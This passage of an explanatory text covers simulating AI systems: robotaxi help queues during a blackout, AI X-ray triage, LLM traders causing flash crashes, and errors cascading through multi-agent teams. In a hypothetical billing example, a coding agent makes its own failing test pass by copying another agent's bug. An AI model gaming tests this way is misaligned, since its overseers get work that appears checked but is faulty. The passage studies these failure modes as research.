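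The closest warning came ten weeks before the blackout, in a draft of the law review article *Regulating Robotaxis* (Walker Smith and Wansley, 2026). The article calls for emergency planning that covers problems including overwhelmed remote assistants and roads obstructed by automated vehicles. It also calls for regulators to make robotaxi companies take part in simulations of different emergencies. These could include drills with real staff, which would test whether anyone answers the hotline, and computer models, which could try thousands of combinations of staff and demand.

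Daw and Hampshire (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, used queueing theory to work out how many remote staff a driverless fleet needs. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites Goodall's estimate that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States. The estimate assumes that a car needs five minutes of help once every 397 hours. In the blackout model, even at the 20% share, a car requests help once every 15 minutes of driving, about 1,600 times as often. An estimate based on ordinary driving therefore doesn't show how many operators a fleet needs when the same event prompts every car to request help.

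Waymo had also experienced smaller outages, and its December post said that its confirmation procedure had been effective in them. A modeller inside the company could have started with a model of one of those outages and increased the number of dark signals. The modeller could also have raised the request rate until the assistants saturated, without specifying a cause. This gives the same threshold of 40 requests a minute whether the requests come from a blackout, a flood or a faulty software update.

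Hindsight still helps with the structure of the model, which depends on knowing that the cars send requests about dark signals and stay stopped in the road while they wait. The company's engineers presumably knew both facts, but outside critics had to guess. The 2023 editorial warned that a network failure could cut cars off, in which case no requests would get through and extra assistants would be useless. A model of that scenario would have missed the failure that occurred in 2025, and the queue model does not cover a network failure.

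### Simulating AI triage before a hospital uses it

Hospital researchers have used queue simulations to test an AI system before deploying it. Radiologists often read X-rays in the order they arrive. AI triage software analyses each image first and moves those with urgent findings to the front of the list. In Hamburg, Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues wrote their own simulation of a hospital's reading queue to find out which patients would benefit and which would be worse off (*Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, 2020).

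They took the timing of arrivals and reports from 1,408 real examinations, and the frequency of eight kinds of finding from 600 X-rays that a radiologist had labelled. In the simulation, an X-ray machine produces images, the AI sorts them, making errors at the rates measured for a real image classifier, and a radiologist works through the list. They simulated 11,000 days and about a million X-rays for each way of ordering the list. With the existing order, the average time from X-ray to finished report was about 80 minutes, the same as they had measured in the hospital.

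AI triage cut the average time for X-rays showing a collapsed lung, the most urgent finding, from 80.1 to 35.6 minutes, but raised it for normal X-rays from 80.2 to 113.9 minutes. Reordering the list does not make the radiologist any faster, so when urgent patients wait less, others wait longer. With a simulated classifier that made no mistakes, the average for normal X-rays rose further, to 131.5 minutes, because more of the sick patients were correctly placed ahead of them. Testing the classifier's accuracy would not have revealed this delay, which grows as accuracy improves.

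Patients whose illness the AI misses are in more danger, because they go to the back of the list with the healthy ones. The classifier missed 18% of collapsed lungs at the setting that gave the shortest average times, and the longest time for a patient with that finding rose from 890 to 1,178 minutes. Baltruschat and colleagues first tried a more sensitive setting that missed only 5% of each finding but raised many more false alarms. These crowded the front of the list, and the longest time rose to 1,293 minutes.

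A limit on waiting worked better. Any X-ray that had been on the list too long moved to the front, whatever the AI had concluded. The longest time for a collapsed lung fell to 979 minutes, while the average rose only slightly, to 38.5. The average for normal X-rays was still 114.4 minutes, but the longest time fell from 2,093 to 1,412. As with the robotaxis, a time limit protects against the worst delays even when nobody knows what caused them.

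The longest times are weak evidence, since each comes from a single patient among tens of thousands with the same finding, and they don't show how many others waited nearly as long. The virtual radiologist also keeps to the recorded working speeds even when the list is long, whereas a real one might work faster or call a colleague. The averages are more reliable. The direction of the main effect also has some support from practice. Radiology Business' *AI triage software significantly reduces radiology report turnaround times, with a caveat* reports that researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the University of Chicago found that triage software shortened reporting times for CT scans showing blood clots in the lungs.

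Later work covers more complicated departments. *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms* (2024), by Thompson, Levine and colleagues at the FDA, derives average waits for departments with one or several radiologists. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) extends that approach to several AI devices that share one reading list, each looking for a different disease. It compares moving every flagged case to the front of the list with ranking the diseases by how quickly they need treatment. The choice matters because a patient correctly flagged by one device may still wait behind patients flagged by another, and a trial of either device alone would not show that delay.

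## Correlated action: simulated markets and flash crashes

In the San Francisco blackout, the same event prompted many robotaxis to ask for help at once. This is an example of correlated action, in which agents do the same thing at the same time because they share a model, a prompt or a source of information. Correlated action can also do damage where there is no queue to overload, and financial markets are a well-studied example. One investor who sells a few hundred shares barely moves the price, but if thousands do so within the same few minutes, they run out of buyers and the price can collapse.

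### The 2010 Flash Crash and the models built after it

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by about 9% and recovered within the hour. At the lowest point, American companies had lost about a trillion dollars in value. One trader's very large sale helped start the fall, and automated trading programs helped keep it going.

Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues (2012), in *An agent based model of the E-Mini S&P 500*, simulated the market for E-mini futures, contracts that track an index of 500 large US companies. Their traders are rule-based and neither forecast nor learn. Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge (2018), in *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk*, rebuilt the model with these traders:

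| Trader | Number | Average time between actions | Most it can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small traders | 6,500 | 2 hours | no limit |
| Fundamental buyers and sellers | 2,500 | 1 minute | no limit |
| Opportunistic traders | 1,600 | 2 minutes | 120 |
| Market makers | 320 | 20 seconds | 120 |
| High-frequency traders | 16 | 0.35 seconds | 120 |
| Distressed sellers | 1 or more | 10 seconds | no limit |

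The 16 high-frequency traders are about one in 700 of the population, but they carry out almost 40% of its actions.

A crash begins when a distressed seller arrives with a large position to sell at any price. Each of its orders can be up to a fixed percentage of total market volume in the previous minute. The fast traders buy some of this, but they soon reach their limit of 120 and have to sell again, often to one another. Their reselling raises the trading volume, which allows the distressed seller to place even larger orders. Researchers found that high-frequency traders also rapidly passed contracts among themselves on the day of the real crash.

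Suppose the seller aims to make up 10% of trading volume, and each contract it sells changes hands five times before it reaches someone who keeps it. Total volume then settles at twice its ordinary level, and the seller sells twice as fast as it otherwise would. If each contract changes hands ten times, volume and selling keep growing until the seller has nothing left to sell. Traders also tend to hold back their orders in a crisis, which leaves gaps between the remaining offers to buy, so the price has to fall further for each sale to find a buyer.

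Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues (2014) later looked for warning signs in the order book, the list of unfilled offers to buy and sell. They found indicators that can signal a likely flash crash about a minute before it happens, and confirmed them on real order data.

*Rock around the Clock* (Jacob Leal, Napoletano and colleagues, 2014) uses a different model to test whether fast traders are necessary for a crash. Its market has 10,000 slow traders and 100 fast ones, and each run lasts 1,200 one-minute sessions. The slow traders act every 10 to 40 minutes. They either buy below the asset's true value and sell above it, or follow the latest trend, and they tend to switch to whichever rule has been more profitable. A fast trader acts only when the last price change was larger than its own threshold, which is between 0 and 20%. It then buys or sells with equal probability.

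Jacob Leal and colleagues counted a flash crash whenever the price fell by at least 5% and recovered within 30 minutes. They found an average of 8.8 per run, each lasting about 14 minutes. Without the fast traders, there were no flash crashes and the price was a quarter as volatile.

In this model, a crash happens only when the fast traders' large orders leave a wide gap between the best offers to buy and to sell, while most of the active fast traders are selling and most of the slow ones are buying. Trades then take place only at the low end of the gap.

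Traders who decide by coin toss often end up on the same side when the group is small. A price change of 1% exceeds the thresholds of about five fast traders, and the chance that at least four of the five sell is 19%. A fall of 5% activates about 25, and the chance that at least 20 of them sell is only 0.2%. The crash therefore activates enough fast traders to balance the market again, which helps explain the quick recovery. These traders act together because the same price change activates them, and they sell together by chance, not because they share an opinion or a model.

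The effect of order cancellation is also hard to guess from the rules. Fast traders normally withdraw unfilled orders after one session. When Jacob Leal and colleagues made them leave orders in place for 20 sessions, the number of crashes fell from 8.8 per run to one, but the average crash lasted 24 minutes instead of 14, because old orders near the bottom held the price down. A regulator who charged for cancellations might get fewer but longer crashes.

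This is good evidence about the model but weaker evidence about real markets. The model's 8.8 crashes in 1,200 minutes amount to nearly three per 6.5-hour trading day, far more than the market for a major share index experiences. The model reproduces familiar statistical features of real prices, such as the clustering of calm and turbulent periods, both with and without the fast traders, so these features cannot show which version is closer to reality.

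### Why shared errors do not average out

LLM agents add another reason for traders to act together, because copies of one model, or different models trained on similar text, may reason alike. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) use simple statistics in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* to show why adding more of these traders does not cancel out what they have in common.

Each agent's action can be split into two parts. One part corrects the price. For example, if an agent has information that a share is worth $120 and sees it trading at $100, the $20 gap leads it to buy. The other part, the residual, is everything the gap does not explain, such as a response to recent trends, commentary or the agent's own shortage of cash. If the residuals of different agents are unrelated, one agent's excessive buying tends to offset another's excessive selling.

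Let σ² be the variance of one agent's residual, which measures how widely it varies. Let ρ be the average correlation between the residuals of two agents, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the sum of N residuals consists of N individual variances of σ² each, plus N(N − 1) shared terms of ρσ² each, one for every ordered pair of agents. To turn the sum into an average, we divide it by N, which divides its variance by N²:

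variance of the average = [N × σ² + N(N − 1) × ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ².

The term (1 − ρ)σ² / N shrinks as the number of agents, N, grows, but ρσ² does not depend on N, so adding agents cannot bring the total below ρσ².

Ross and colleagues measured σ² = 0.021 and a floor of ρσ² = 0.010, which makes ρ about 0.48. The part that can average out is the difference, 0.011:

- For one agent, the variance is 0.011 + 0.010 = 0.021.
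- For eight agents, it is 0.011 / 8 + 0.010, or about 0.0114.
- For eight agents with unrelated residuals, it would be 0.021 / 8, or about 0.0026.

The average of eight such models therefore has more than four times the variance it would have if they were independent. Even the average of a million of them would have only slightly less variance than the average of two independent agents.

### Three experiments with LLM traders

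Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 market scenarios that varied the gap between price and true value, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. They averaged five replies per scenario from each model, subtracted the part of the model's action that the gap explained, and correlated the residuals for all 21 pairs of models. Pairs with higher average scores on general tests of ability had more strongly correlated residuals. Depending on the test, ability and a shared provider together explained 48% or 58% of the variation in correlation between pairs, but sharing a provider made no significant difference.

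The 21 pairs are weaker evidence than 21 independent observations would be, because each model appears in six pairs and one unusual model shifts all six results. An ordinary regression treats the pairs as independent, so its p-value, here 0.001 or less, is probably too small. The finding about providers is weaker still, because an appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies, and any seven of them include only three same-company pairs. The two measures of ability also give very different rankings for one of the listed models, GPT-5.4-nano, which is second from the bottom on one and third from the top on the other.

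Residuals can also be correlated without being errors, for example when several models sensibly take the same analyst's view into account. Better models may do this more consistently. Averaging five replies also removes much of each model's randomness. A trader that acted on a single reply would have a higher variance but the same floor, because the floor depends only on the part of the residuals that agents share. Copies of a single model would probably have a higher floor, since they also share that model's peculiarities.

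In the second experiment, Ross and colleagues put LLM traders into a simulated market for one asset, along with "noise traders" who buy and sell at random. The asset's true value starts at $100, rises to $120 after a third of the 100 rounds, and drops to $90 after two-thirds. Each LLM trader receives a slightly inaccurate estimate of this value. After every round, the price moves in proportion to the traders' average net purchase.

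For all three models tested, the price followed the true value more closely as the share of LLM traders grew. When all the traders were LLM agents, the average error was about $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, did worst because it traded more cautiously than the others when there was a gap between price and value. Correlated action was useful here because the agents agreed on something roughly true. But this is roughly what one would expect from the design, since the agents were told approximately what the asset was worth and the noise traders were not.

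The third experiment keeps the same market but gives every agent eight pieces of commentary in every round. In the neutral version, the comments are general and point in different directions. In the other version, all eight claim that the estimate of true value is 25–30% too high and tell the agents to trade on a lower figure. With neutral comments, every order moved the price towards the true value. With false comments, the share of orders that did so fell to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet. When all traders were LLM agents, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders alone.

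After the jump to $120, for example, an agent that trusts the commentary lowers the estimate to between $84 and $96, depending on how it reads the percentage. The price is still near $100, so the agent concludes that the asset is overpriced and sells when it should buy. The other agents have all read the same comments and also sell, so each additional LLM trader adds to the error.

Ross and colleagues ran five seeds per condition in the second experiment and three in the third. These are enough to establish a fivefold increase in error, but too few for finer comparisons, such as which model makes prices most volatile. More seeds would not make the result more general, because every run uses the same two jumps in value and the same pool of comments.

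A more serious gap is that no condition gave different agents different false commentary, some too optimistic and some too pessimistic. Without that comparison, the experiment cannot separate the harm done by bad information from the extra harm done when agents all receive the same bad information. It also never varied the number of agents to test the floor directly. The title's claim that better models can create riskier systems therefore rests mainly on the 21 pairs.

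### Measuring decisions first, then simulating the market

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) measured how language models decide, then built a market with hundreds of simple agents that follow the measured behaviour. The aim was to avoid most of the cost of calling a model for every decision.

They began with a grid of 108 situations, each describing an investor who holds 300 shares of a stock. The situations cover every combination of three stocks, nine recent price changes from −6% to +6%, whether the investor has just bought the shares or is already 3% down, and whether there is no news or a single false headline about an investigation into the company's accounts. GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash each responded to every situation three times, choosing to buy, sell or hold. Because the headline is invented, no model can have memorized it, as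 models sometimes do with famous hoaxes.

After the headline, DeepSeek and Gemini sold in every case and Luna sold in 77%. When they sold, they nearly always sold the whole holding. The models differed much more when only the price changed. Luna never traded without a headline. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6% and the investor was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had only just acquired its shares, but sometimes sold if it was losing money.

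Wang and Saxena then turned the answers into probabilities. Combining the three stocks gives nine answers for each of 36 market states, so if a model sold in six of the nine, its selling probability in that state is 67%. They interpolated for prices between the grid points. Measuring the grid took 324 calls per model. Calling a model for every decision would need 300,000 calls for 50 one-hour runs, because 400 agents that each decide every four minutes make 6,000 decisions an hour.

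One asset trades in the simulated market for an hour, in one-second steps. The asset's true value stays at $100. Each share sold lowers the price slightly, and this effect can be up to five times as large when the price is volatile. "Value traders" push the price back up by buying 80 shares per second for every dollar the price is below $100. Each LLM-based agent holds 300 shares and decides once every 240 seconds, which is how long one widely used multi-agent trading program takes to reach a decision. The agents decide at different moments within that cycle.

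The false headline appears after ten minutes and reaches about 93% of the agents. In a market without these agents, it lowers the price by only 0.1%. Wang and Saxena define a flash crash as a fall in price to at least 5% below true value. With DeepSeek agents, 2% of runs crashed when there were 100 agents, 92% when there were 200, and all of them when there were 300. The rates for Gemini and Luna were within eight percentage points of these.

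A rough calculation shows what drives the result. The price stops falling when the value traders buy as fast as the agents sell, so

fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second / 80.

If 93% of 200 agents sell 300 shares each over 240 seconds, they sell about 233 shares per second, which gives an estimated fall of about $2.90, too small to count as a crash. The simulated price falls further because sales arrive irregularly, in blocks of 300, and because each block moves the price more as the market becomes volatile. When Wang and Saxena switched off that growing sensitivity, or had each agent split its sale into four orders, 200 agents caused no crashes, but 400 or more still did. A calculation using only averages would therefore not have shown the danger at 200 agents.

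Agents can also worsen a fall that they did not start. In another scenario, an outside seller sold 220,000 shares in five minutes, which lowered the price by 9.2% when no agents were present. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the average fall was 17.3%, because falling prices led them to sell too. With Luna agents, it stayed at 9.2%, because Luna does not react to price changes. A model can therefore react like other models to one kind of event but not to another, so a single correlation figure summarizes the risk poorly.

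One weakness of the method is that each simulated agent draws its decision independently, whereas real copies of a model would all be looking at the same stock and the same headline. If Luna always sells in some situations and never in others, the copies would all sell together or not at all, and independent draws at the average rate of 77% would miss this. Wang and Saxena partly tested this by having Luna make the decisions live for ten minutes after the headline, which took 10,003 calls. With 200 agents, the market crashed in nine runs out of ten, the same as with the stored probabilities. With 400, it crashed in all five runs.

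Nine answers per state is also a small sample when a model behaves inconsistently. Wang and Saxena resampled the answers to test how much their results depended on chance. The deepening of the outside crash varied little, with most estimates for 400 DeepSeek agents between 15.8% and 18.1%. But for a smaller outside sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes, the estimated crash rate with 800 Gemini agents ranged from 0% to 100%.

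### Which safeguards worked

Wang and Saxena tested three safeguards that operate outside the language model:

- A freeze stops all new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute.
- A loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3%, and prevents it from holding more than 300 shares.
- A second-source rule lets an agent act on a headline only if another source confirms it.

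They also simulated the trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks. The pause begins when the price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band set 5% above and below its average over the previous five minutes. The table gives the average deepest fall in price with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Safeguard | False headline | Smaller outside sale | Larger outside sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
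| Freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Exchange pause only | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The second-source rule completely prevents the headline crash but does nothing when agents react to prices. It also depends on the second source being independent. If half of 400 agents wrongly accept the headline as confirmed, 88% of runs still crash. The freeze works against all three shocks because the price triggers it, regardless of why the agents sell.

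The exchange never paused trading in the 300 runs with the headline. The agents' sales arrived over four minutes, so the five-minute average fell along with the price, and the gap between them never stayed wide enough to trigger a pause. After the larger outside sale, the exchange paused trading about twice per run, which limited the damage but did not prevent it.

A loss limit should stop an agent from trading rather than make it sell. When Wang and Saxena replaced the limit with a stop-loss, an order that automatically sells once a loss reaches 3%, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first sales pushed other agents past the 3% threshold, and those agents' sales triggered more. A stop-loss is a common precaution for a single investor, so a company that tests one agent alone could easily adopt it.

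Agents can trigger the freeze unnecessarily through ordinary trading. In a calm hour, it halted 400 DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times and 400 Gemini agents an average of 2.4 times. Making the freeze less sensitive reduced these false alarms to 0.2 and 1.5.

Mixing models helped only somewhat. With the three models in equal numbers, 200 agents still crashed the market in 92% of headline runs, because all three models sell on the headline. After the larger outside sale, the mixture reduced the fall from 17.3% to 12.8%, because a third of the agents now ran on Luna, which ignores the price. Giving DeepSeek agents five investor personalities, such as a retiree or a day trader, cut the crash rate with 200 agents to 4%, but 400 agents still crashed the market in every run.

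### What the design choices decide

Ross and colleagues found that LLM traders steady a market when their information is sound, while Wang and Saxena found that such traders can turn a moderate fall into a crash without any false news. Much of this difference comes from the information the agents receive. In the first market, the agents receive an estimate of true value, so they can recognise when a price is too low. In the second, they see only recent prices, their own holding and perhaps a headline, so they cannot tell whether a falling price is a bargain or a collapse, and it is left to the value traders to correct it. Applying either result to a real trading program would require knowing what information the program receives and how much weight it gives that information.

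A fixed true value makes mispricing easy to measure, but together with the value traders it also guarantees a recovery. These traders always value the asset at $100, never run out of money and never panic, whereas real buyers withdrew in 2010. The model might therefore understate how long a crash would last. It also leaves out ordinary human investors, some of whom might buy at a low price, though they could also panic more than LLM traders do. A fixed value also favours any safeguard that stops agents from selling, because the price always recovers. Wang and Saxena checked this by making the true value fall by 8%. Without safeguards, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value. With the freeze and the loss limit, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value, so the safeguards did not trap investors in an overpriced stock.

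Market depth largely determines how many agents it takes to cause a crash. With twice as many value traders, 200 agents caused no headline crashes, though 400 still did every time. In markets up to ten times deeper, the number of agents needed grew roughly in proportion to depth. The finding that 200 agents are dangerous therefore applies only to a thinly traded stock. A market five times as deep would take about 1,500 agents. That is about 1% of the AI trading accounts that the brokerage Robinhood reported in September 2026, but those accounts would all have to trade the same stock on the same model's decisions.

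Faster decisions can deepen a crash, even though the agents respond to more up-to-date prices. When DeepSeek agents decided every 60 seconds instead of every 240, the larger outside sale led to a fall of 35.9% instead of 17.3%, because more of them sold before the value traders could catch up. Giving each agent its own cycle of one to ten minutes spread out the sales and made the headline crash less likely. The crash rate dropped from 100% to 13% with 400 agents, but was still 97% with 600. Real trading programs do not share a clock, so the main results probably overstate the danger for a given number of agents.

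### The Bank of England's simulations

The Bank of England has used agent-based models of markets for years. Its staff working paper *The deeds of speed* models sudden price movements and how easily traders can buy and sell during them. *Risk.net* reported in *Bank of England mustering unit to model system-wide stresses* that the Bank was setting up a permanent team of about six to ten people, whose first task was to build agent-based models of market-wide stress.

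In 2026 the Bank extended this work to AI agents. A parliamentary committee had accused it of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. The Bank rejected this in a letter that lawmakers published in April, and said it was running scenario analysis and simulations. According to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026), the tests focus on herding that could amplify a sell-off in already stressed markets. The Insider's *Банк Англии смоделировал обвал рынков из-за скоординированного поведения ИИ-агентов*, a Russian-language report on the same letter, adds that the Bank is exploring whether agents would herd less if their objectives took account of public policy goals.

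Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in June that AI agents could make a crisis more volatile if they respond alike to similar prompts. The Bank is studying this with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank. The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* reports that they are considering circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a market. Wang and Saxena's results suggest that the trigger needs careful design, because the existing exchange pause did not react to the headline crashes, while a freeze triggered by a sharp fall within one minute did.

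In November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee pointed out that AI agents could speed up withdrawals and sales even when each one works as intended. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes Project Logos, in which the Bank and the Bank for International Settlements study AI agents that manage portfolios in simulated markets. The committee considers the use of such agents limited so far in the most important parts of the financial system. In a survey published in October, 80% of responding firms used agents to support decisions that people control, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Modellers therefore have little real trading by autonomous LLM agents to compare with their simulations.

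## Cascades: errors that spread from agent to agent

A cascade is a failure in which one component's fault causes faults in others, which cause more. The agents fail one after another, and most would have worked properly if an earlier agent had not passed the fault on. This distinguishes a cascade from correlated action, such as hundreds of LLM traders selling on the same false headline, where each would have sold even if it had been the only one to read it. The two can combine, as in a flash crash where the first sales lower the price and the lower price makes other traders sell.

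One way to tell a cascade from a shared cause is to repair the original fault and see what remains. Russo (2026), in *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems*, gives an invented example in which several coding agents work on one billing program. One agent rewrites a function so that a billing period wrongly leaves out its last day. If other agents' code fails only because it uses this function, correcting the function fixes everything, so the failures had a shared cause. But suppose a second agent makes its own failing test pass by leaving out the last day in its own function too. That function now gives March 30 days, and still does after someone corrects the first.

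### The branching model

The simplest model of a cascade treats an error like an infectious disease. Each agent with the error reaches k other agents, and each of those adopts it with probability p. The average number of new faulty agents that one faulty agent produces is the branching ratio:

R = k × p.

With k = 4 and p = 0.2, R is 0.8. The first agent passes the error to 0.8 others on average, those pass it to 0.64, and so on. The error therefore affects an average of 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 agents before it dies out. In 41% of cases (0.8⁴) it never leaves the first agent, but a few cascades are much larger than five agents.

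With p = 0.3, R is 1.2, so each generation is on average a fifth larger than the last, and in a large enough network nothing in the model stops the growth. Many errors still die out early by chance. Let x be the probability that an error dies out. For this to happen, each of the four routes must either fail to transmit the error (probability 0.7) or transmit it to an agent from which it later dies out (probability 0.3x). This gives x = (0.7 + 0.3x)⁴, so x is about 0.6. A tester who planted one error in such a system would have about a 60% chance of seeing it die out and wrongly concluding that the system was safe.

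Small changes in p matter most when R is just below one. Raising p from 0.225 to 0.2475 raises R from 0.9 to 0.99 and the average cascade from 10 agents to 100.

In NetLogo, the modeller connects the turtles with links. Each turtle that failed on the previous tick gets one chance, with probability p, to pass the error to each linked turtle that still works. BehaviorSpace can then vary p and run several hundred seeds at each value. The modeller should look at all the final counts and not just their average, because above the threshold the runs usually fall into two groups, one where only a handful of turtles fail and one where a large part of the network does.

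A version with four two-way links per turtle will not reproduce the figures above. An error that arrives over one link can spread onward along only the other three, so with p = 0.3 the branching ratio is 0.9. In a large, randomly wired network, the error affects about 13 agents on average before dying out, and it can spread without limit only if p is above one-third. To match the simple calculation, the modeller needs one-way links, with four leading out of each turtle.

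### The threshold model

The branching model gives every message an independent chance of success, but people often join in only when enough others have. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this in 1978 with an imaginary crowd of 100 people. One will riot unprompted, one will join if one other person is rioting, one needs two others, and so on up to 99. Everyone ends up rioting, because each new rioter is enough to bring in the next. But if the person who needs one other rioter is replaced by someone who needs two, only the first person riots. The two crowds are almost identical, so a crowd's average willingness to riot is a poor predictor of how many people will.

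In 2002 Duncan Watts modelled a network in which each agent fails once a certain share of its neighbours has failed. He found that large cascades happen only when the network has an intermediate number of links. Failures cannot spread far if there are too few links, because the network is in separate pieces, and if there are too many, one failed neighbour is too small a share to make an agent fail.

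The NetLogo program needs only a different condition. A turtle fails if

failed neighbours ≥ required share × all neighbours.

As in *Segregation*, a turtle without neighbours meets the condition automatically, so all isolated turtles will fail on the first tick unless the modeller excludes them. The order in which turtles act matters less than it did for Schelling, because if failures are permanent, updating the turtles in turn instead of all at once changes how fast the failure spreads but not how far.

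### Network shape

The two models lead to nearly opposite conclusions about which networks are dangerous. The table shows how many of ten agents fail when one fails at the start. In the threshold model, an agent fails when at least half of its neighbours have failed. The figures for the branching model are averages with p = 0.3.

| Network | Threshold model | Branching model |
|---|---|---|
| Ring, each agent linked to two others | 10 | 1.9 |
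| Star, starting at the central agent | 10 | 3.7 |
| Star, starting at an outer agent | 1 | 2.0 |
| Every agent linked to every other | 1 | 9.1 |

Adding links between agents gives an error more chances to spread in the branching model, but in the threshold model it also gives each agent more healthy neighbours to outweigh a faulty one. Before changing who talks to whom, a designer therefore needs to know whether an agent will accept a claim from one source or wait for several to agree.

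Uneven networks are more dangerous in the branching model than their average number of links suggests, because an error that follows links tends to arrive at well-connected agents. Russo uses a standard formula for the average number of onward links that the error finds when it arrives:

onward links = (average of k² − average of k) / average of k.

If every agent has four links, the formula gives (16 − 4) / 4 = 3 onward links, as before. In a ring, where every agent has two links, it gives one. Now take a large random network with the same mix of links as a star, where nine agents have one link for every agent that has nine. The average number of links is 1.8, but the formula gives (9 − 1.8) / 1.8 = 4 onward links. Spread sustains itself when p exceeds one divided by the number of onward links, so the threshold for this network is 25%. In a single star, an error can travel at most two steps.

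Russo applied the formula to 33,105 changes that coding agents had submitted to 2,731 public software projects. Two changes count as linked if they were open at the same time and modified the same file. Across all projects, a change had 2.6 links on average, but a change reached by following a link had about 108 other links. Most projects had no linked changes at all. Thirteen projects, which contained 42.5% of all the changes, had thresholds below 5%. This means that an error that crossed one link in twenty could keep spreading in a random network where each change had the same number of links as in the real one.

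Russo did not measure how often a fault actually crosses a link, so these thresholds show only where errors have many opportunities to spread. The links also accumulated over seven months. One change had 731 links, but no project ever had more than 139 changes open at once, and a fault cannot travel back to a change that has already closed. In the project with the lowest threshold, 96% of the links ran through documentation and automated testing files, which may transmit faults less often than ordinary code. When only code files were counted, the threshold was still below 5% in ten of the thirteen projects.

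### Experiments with teams of LLM agents

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, fitted a form of the branching model to small teams of LLM agents. In each round, an agent adopts the error with probability β from each faulty agent whose messages it reads, and an agent that already has the error drops it with probability δ. A small error grows at first if

β × ρ > δ,

where ρ is the network's spectral radius, which measures how fast the number of routes through the network grows as the routes get longer. For five agents who all read one another, ρ is 4. For a star of five with two-way links, it is 2.

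To fit the model, Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a random codeword and counted how many agents repeated it over five rounds, with 20 trials for each network shape. The fitted curves typically differed from the observed ones by 3 to 7 percentage points. This is weak support for the model, since each curve had two adjustable parameters and only four data points to match. Agents also have no reason to doubt a codeword, so the test measures copying rather than belief. When they fitted the model to records of agents receiving false claims, the typical error was about 17 percentage points.

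In a one-way chain, ρ is zero because every route ends at the last agent, so by the criterion an error can never grow. Yet the codeword reached 92% of the chain. An error that nearly every agent passes on will fill a short chain even though each agent passes it to only one other. The difference between dying out and spreading without limit therefore matters much less for a team of five than for a network of thousands.

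The fitted value of β also varied, from 0.92 in the chain to 0.37 when every agent read all the others, possibly because a single message has less influence when an agent reads four at once. That would be closer to the threshold model. Whatever the reason, a modeller cannot safely measure p in one network and use it in another.

Xie and colleagues then tested a more realistic error, an outdated notice that a data source had moved, in six widely used programs for running agent teams. Every agent ended up relying on the notice in five of the programs, and 89% did in the sixth, even though some teams included a reviewer. But the notice was in the first agent's instructions, which it was supposed to follow, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often an agent initially accepts a doubtful claim.

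In the two programs where a central agent directs the others, an error planted in the central agent infected 100% of the team, while one planted in a worker led to infection rates of 10% and 16%. Both models predict this pattern for a star. However, one worker is 25% of a team of four, so if the rates are shares of agents, rates below 25% mean that the worker often did not repeat the error itself. In those cases, the centre had nothing to block.

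*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes controlled scenarios for 15 kinds of failure. In one, five agents handle a medical case in sequence. The second proposes the treatment that guidelines recommend, and the third, which plays a biased senior doctor, proposes a wrong one. The last two are an auditor and a summariser. The final plan was wrong in none of ten runs. When the auditor's and summariser's prompts described the doctor as highly experienced, it was wrong in all ten, although the same prompts warned that authorities can be mistaken.

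One sentence about the sender thus raised the chance of passing on the error from about zero to about one, while the agents, links and evidence stayed the same. Ten runs cannot establish either extreme exactly, because a true error rate as high as a quarter could still produce ten clean runs. The auditor was also a weak safeguard by design, since its instructions limited it to procedural checks, such as allergies and doses, and left it little scope to object to the doctor's reasoning.

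Another scenario resembles the threshold model. Ten agents debate how to fix a faulty phone, and a moderator decides. Analysts favour slowing the processor, while software engineers have evidence that repairing the software is the right answer. When the moderator began on the engineers' side but faced seven analysts and three engineers, it ended on the wrong side in all four runs. When it began on the analysts' side and faced seven engineers, it switched to the right answer in three of four runs. Following the majority can therefore spread an error or correct it. Huang and colleagues tested only seven-to-three splits. Varying the split from ten–nil to nil–ten would show how large a majority it takes to change the moderator's decision.

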